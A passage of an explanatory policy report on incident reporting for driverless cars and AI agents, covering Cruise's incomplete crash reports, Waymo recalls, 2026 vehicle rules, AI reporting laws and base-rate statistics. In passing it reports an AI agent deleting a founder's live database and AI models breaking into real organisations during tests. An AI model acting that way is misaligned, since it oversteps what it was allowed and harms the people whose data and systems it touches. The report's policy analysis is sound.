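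The latest version of the order expires in April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported a plan to make it permanent, but according to the law firm Sidley, the proposal was still only on the government's agenda when NHTSA withdrew a separate programme in mid-2026. A permanent rule would be a good opportunity to require mileage reporting.

### What Cruise left out

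On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. Cruise says the car dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. It planned to play the full video at each meeting, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Its staff never mentioned the dragging aloud and preferred to let the "video speak for itself", in the words of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quoted in Fortune (2024). Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video while emphasising that a human driver had hit the woman first.

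The order required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and to update the report within ten days. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and included it only in its 30-day report, which Smith (2024) discusses in notes on the Quinn Emanuel investigation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, partly because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. The state's utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission to operate. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The chief executive resigned, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

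Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Smith points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report barely covers General Motors' role. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December.

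A database that omitted the Cruise taxi's dragging of the pedestrian could have counted this crash correctly and still misled its users. The entry would have shown only a collision that a human driver started and the taxi could hardly have avoided. The dragging was a separate failure of the taxi's software, and it could happen again after any similar collision. An incident report for an AI agent therefore needs to cover what the agent did after its first mistake, and regulators need logs to check the report against.

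### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but regulators have still found specific faults in its cars. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). It also suspended its freeway service (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

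Another recall concerned school buses. US drivers must stop for a bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Schools in Austin documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke this rule, and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall that December.

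On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the update. This shows that the fix was incomplete, but not that it had no effect. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the three months before an update and 30 in the year after it, but the cars drove three times as many miles a month after the update, the rate per mile would have fallen by almost 90 per cent.

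Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The Standing General Order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report a car that passed a school bus without hitting a child. Schools supplied the evidence instead. Software agents rarely have a similar outside observer, so a rule that requires reports only of actual harm would miss many early warnings.

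### New vehicle rules in 2026

Federal officials spent much of 2026 removing rules written for human drivers, such as a requirement that cars have brake pedals even if no human will drive them. NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme to oversee automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech reports that industry comments suggested few companies would take part, while safety groups objected that a voluntary programme would be too weak.

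In July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would develop tests of how automated cars behave and finalize them before the end of President Trump's term. If it meets that deadline, the first national driving tests for these cars will come more than seven years after the first order to report their crashes.

California's DMV announced new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The rules tighten reporting duties and require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

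Police can now issue citations to driverless cars. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, although keeping a public score may still influence it. Cruise's experience fits this, since the $2 million it paid federal authorities was trivial compared with the cost of losing its permits.

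California also requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury rules out only rates above 60 injuries per million miles, about 78 times the reported human rate. The test can expose frequent faults, but the state has to rely on the safety case and later reports for evidence about rare ones.

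### Reporting laws for AI

The European Union, California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws that could cover some AI agents. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Main events covered | Deadline | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the company that provides the system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
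| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | The model's developer | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury or death after loss of control or theft of a model, catastrophic harm, some dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | 2027 |

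The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The reporting duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so in practice it is delayed too.

Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends on what it is used for. The category includes systems that decide who receives public benefits or rank emergency patients, so the law could cover some deaths from wrong decisions about care. Ordinary coding and office agents usually fall outside it. The high-risk rules would probably not have required a report of Replit's deletion of a founder's database, or of most of the 830 data losses in the office company's forecast.

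SB 53 covers even fewer of the harms that agents have caused. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A trading agent that repeated Knight Capital's $460 million loss would fall well short of the damage threshold. The law's loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is injured or killed, so it would not cover the cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests. The law also identifies frontier models by the computing power used in training, so a capable agent built on a smaller model could fall entirely outside the law.

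The laws also differ from the vehicle order in what triggers a report. A car company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause. Under the EU's high-risk rules, the duty to report begins once the provider has established that the system caused the harm, or probably did. If a scheduling agent delays an operation and the patient dies of heart disease, the provider may never establish that link. A rule closer to the vehicle order would require a report whenever a patient died after an agent had moved their operation. Most of those deaths would have nothing to do with the agent, but investigators could look for patterns among them.

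None of these laws requires companies to report how many tasks their agents complete, so the denominator problem remains. Outsiders will also see little of what companies do report. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires companies to disclose incidents publicly. California's emergency services office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

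The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. These steps implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Auditors could check a company's incident records and count its agents' tasks, but none of the three steps requires anyone to publish the results.

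### Waiting for evidence of harm

Some people argue that lawmakers should wait for evidence of harm, because early rules can block a product that would have saved lives. RAND made this case for self-driving cars, and Waymo's later record supports it. If California and other states had banned driverless taxis until mid-2026 and people had driven the same miles, the ban would have prevented about three serious crashes, but the human drivers would have had about 58. Early rules can also target the wrong danger, as a rule based on Uber's crashes before the death in Tempe would have done.

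Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that governments have historically regulated only after major disasters, and that lawmakers should try to foresee the disasters AI could cause. Their examples include a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in 1905, the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911 and the sinking of the Titanic. These cases show that disasters can lead to rules, but a list of such cases leaves out rules made before a disaster. California, for example, passed SB 53 without an AI disaster on the scale the law defines as catastrophic.

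The case against waiting is stronger when adoption is fast. Suppose agents contribute to one death per 10 million tasks and complete a billion tasks in their first year. They will contribute to about 100 deaths, and if a tenth of these become known, the regulator will hear of ten. If it then takes two years to write a rule and the number of tasks per year stays the same, agents will contribute to another 200 deaths. If the number of tasks triples each year, they will contribute to another 1,200. A two-year delay is not a pessimistic assumption, since the Medical Device Amendments became law almost two years after Robins stopped selling the Dalkon Shield.

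Waiting for incident data also fails if most of the expected harm comes from one very large event. Suppose a fault shared by every copy of an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 1,000 people. The average is ten deaths a year, but there is a 90 per cent chance of ten years without any, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. However, nobody can check the 1 per cent estimate against past cases, and anyone who wants a rule can choose a number large enough to justify it.

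This disagreement matters most for rules that delay or ban a product. A duty to report burdens companies far less. NHTSA estimates that its crash-reporting order takes all the companies together about as much time as ten full-time employees would work in a year. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reports essential to the agency's work. Requiring agent companies to report incidents and task counts now would also provide evidence that could settle later arguments. People who want to wait for data have a particular reason to support this requirement, since the data may never become available without it.

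Lawmakers can also limit a known hazard before they know how often it causes harm, as the robot committees did. For example, they could require a tested backup before an agent can delete live data. The rule would be a small burden even if such deletions turned out to be rare, and a company could comply without delaying its product for years. A ban on agents in hospitals would need much better evidence, because it would also prevent any benefit to patients.

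### Old base rates include old rules

Regulation changes the harm rate in later accident records. Layne's count of American robot deaths begins in 1992, six years after the first US robot standard. The estimate of 11 deaths per million robot-years therefore comes from a period when many factories already had fences and safety gates. If those measures halved the death rate, the rate without them would have been 22. A forecaster who uses the lower figure for an agent with no comparable limits on its access assumes protection that the agent doesn't have.

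Incident records can also lead forecasters to overestimate harm. If a rule requiring human approval for payments takes effect halfway through an agent's first year, the incident rate for the first six months will probably be higher than for the rest of the year. The forecaster should estimate the two periods separately.

Measuring a rule's effect is difficult because regulators tend to act after an unusually bad year. Suppose a type of machine kills an average of four people a year, and a regulator introduces a rule after a year with nine deaths. Even if the rule does nothing, the expected number of deaths the next year is four, a fall of more than half. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing several years before and after the rule, or places with and without it, reduces the problem.

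A new reporting duty, such as the EU's, can also make harm appear to rise by increasing the share of incidents that are reported. Anyone using the records should estimate this share separately for the periods before and after the duty begins.
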